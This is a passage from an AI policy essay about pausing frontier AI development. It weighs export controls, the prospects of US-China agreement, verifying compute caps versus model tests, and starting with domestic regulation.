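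Export controls could make a longer wait possible. In the waiting example, extending a one-year lead to three years would raise the chance of reaching the milestone in time from 27% to 56%. But nobody knows whether export controls could extend the lead that much, and they wouldn't stop China from building models it can already build. If the developers still hadn't reached the milestone after three years, they would again have to choose between resuming and letting China take the lead.

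A long wait would probably need China's agreement, and export controls make that harder to get. According to Hot Air, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that in June Anthropic called for laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing. But China's AI safety framework warns that AI is moving towards improving itself at an accelerating rate, so the Chinese government has some reason of its own to want limits. China and the United States have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of inspecting each other's laboratories.

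Inspectors would find log-perplexity difficult to verify abroad, because they would have to run a secret test on the model and be sure that the laboratory wasn't hiding a better model. Computing power is easier to check. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and governments could track the chips and inspect how their owners use them. But a cap on computing power would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. If efficiency tripled every year, the cap would have to be 81 times lower after four years to hold models at the same level.

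The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules. These would let American regulators practise measuring models and judging safety cases before doing so with a suspicious partner. They would also strengthen the United States' position in negotiations, because it would be hard to ask China to hold back models that American companies are still free to build.
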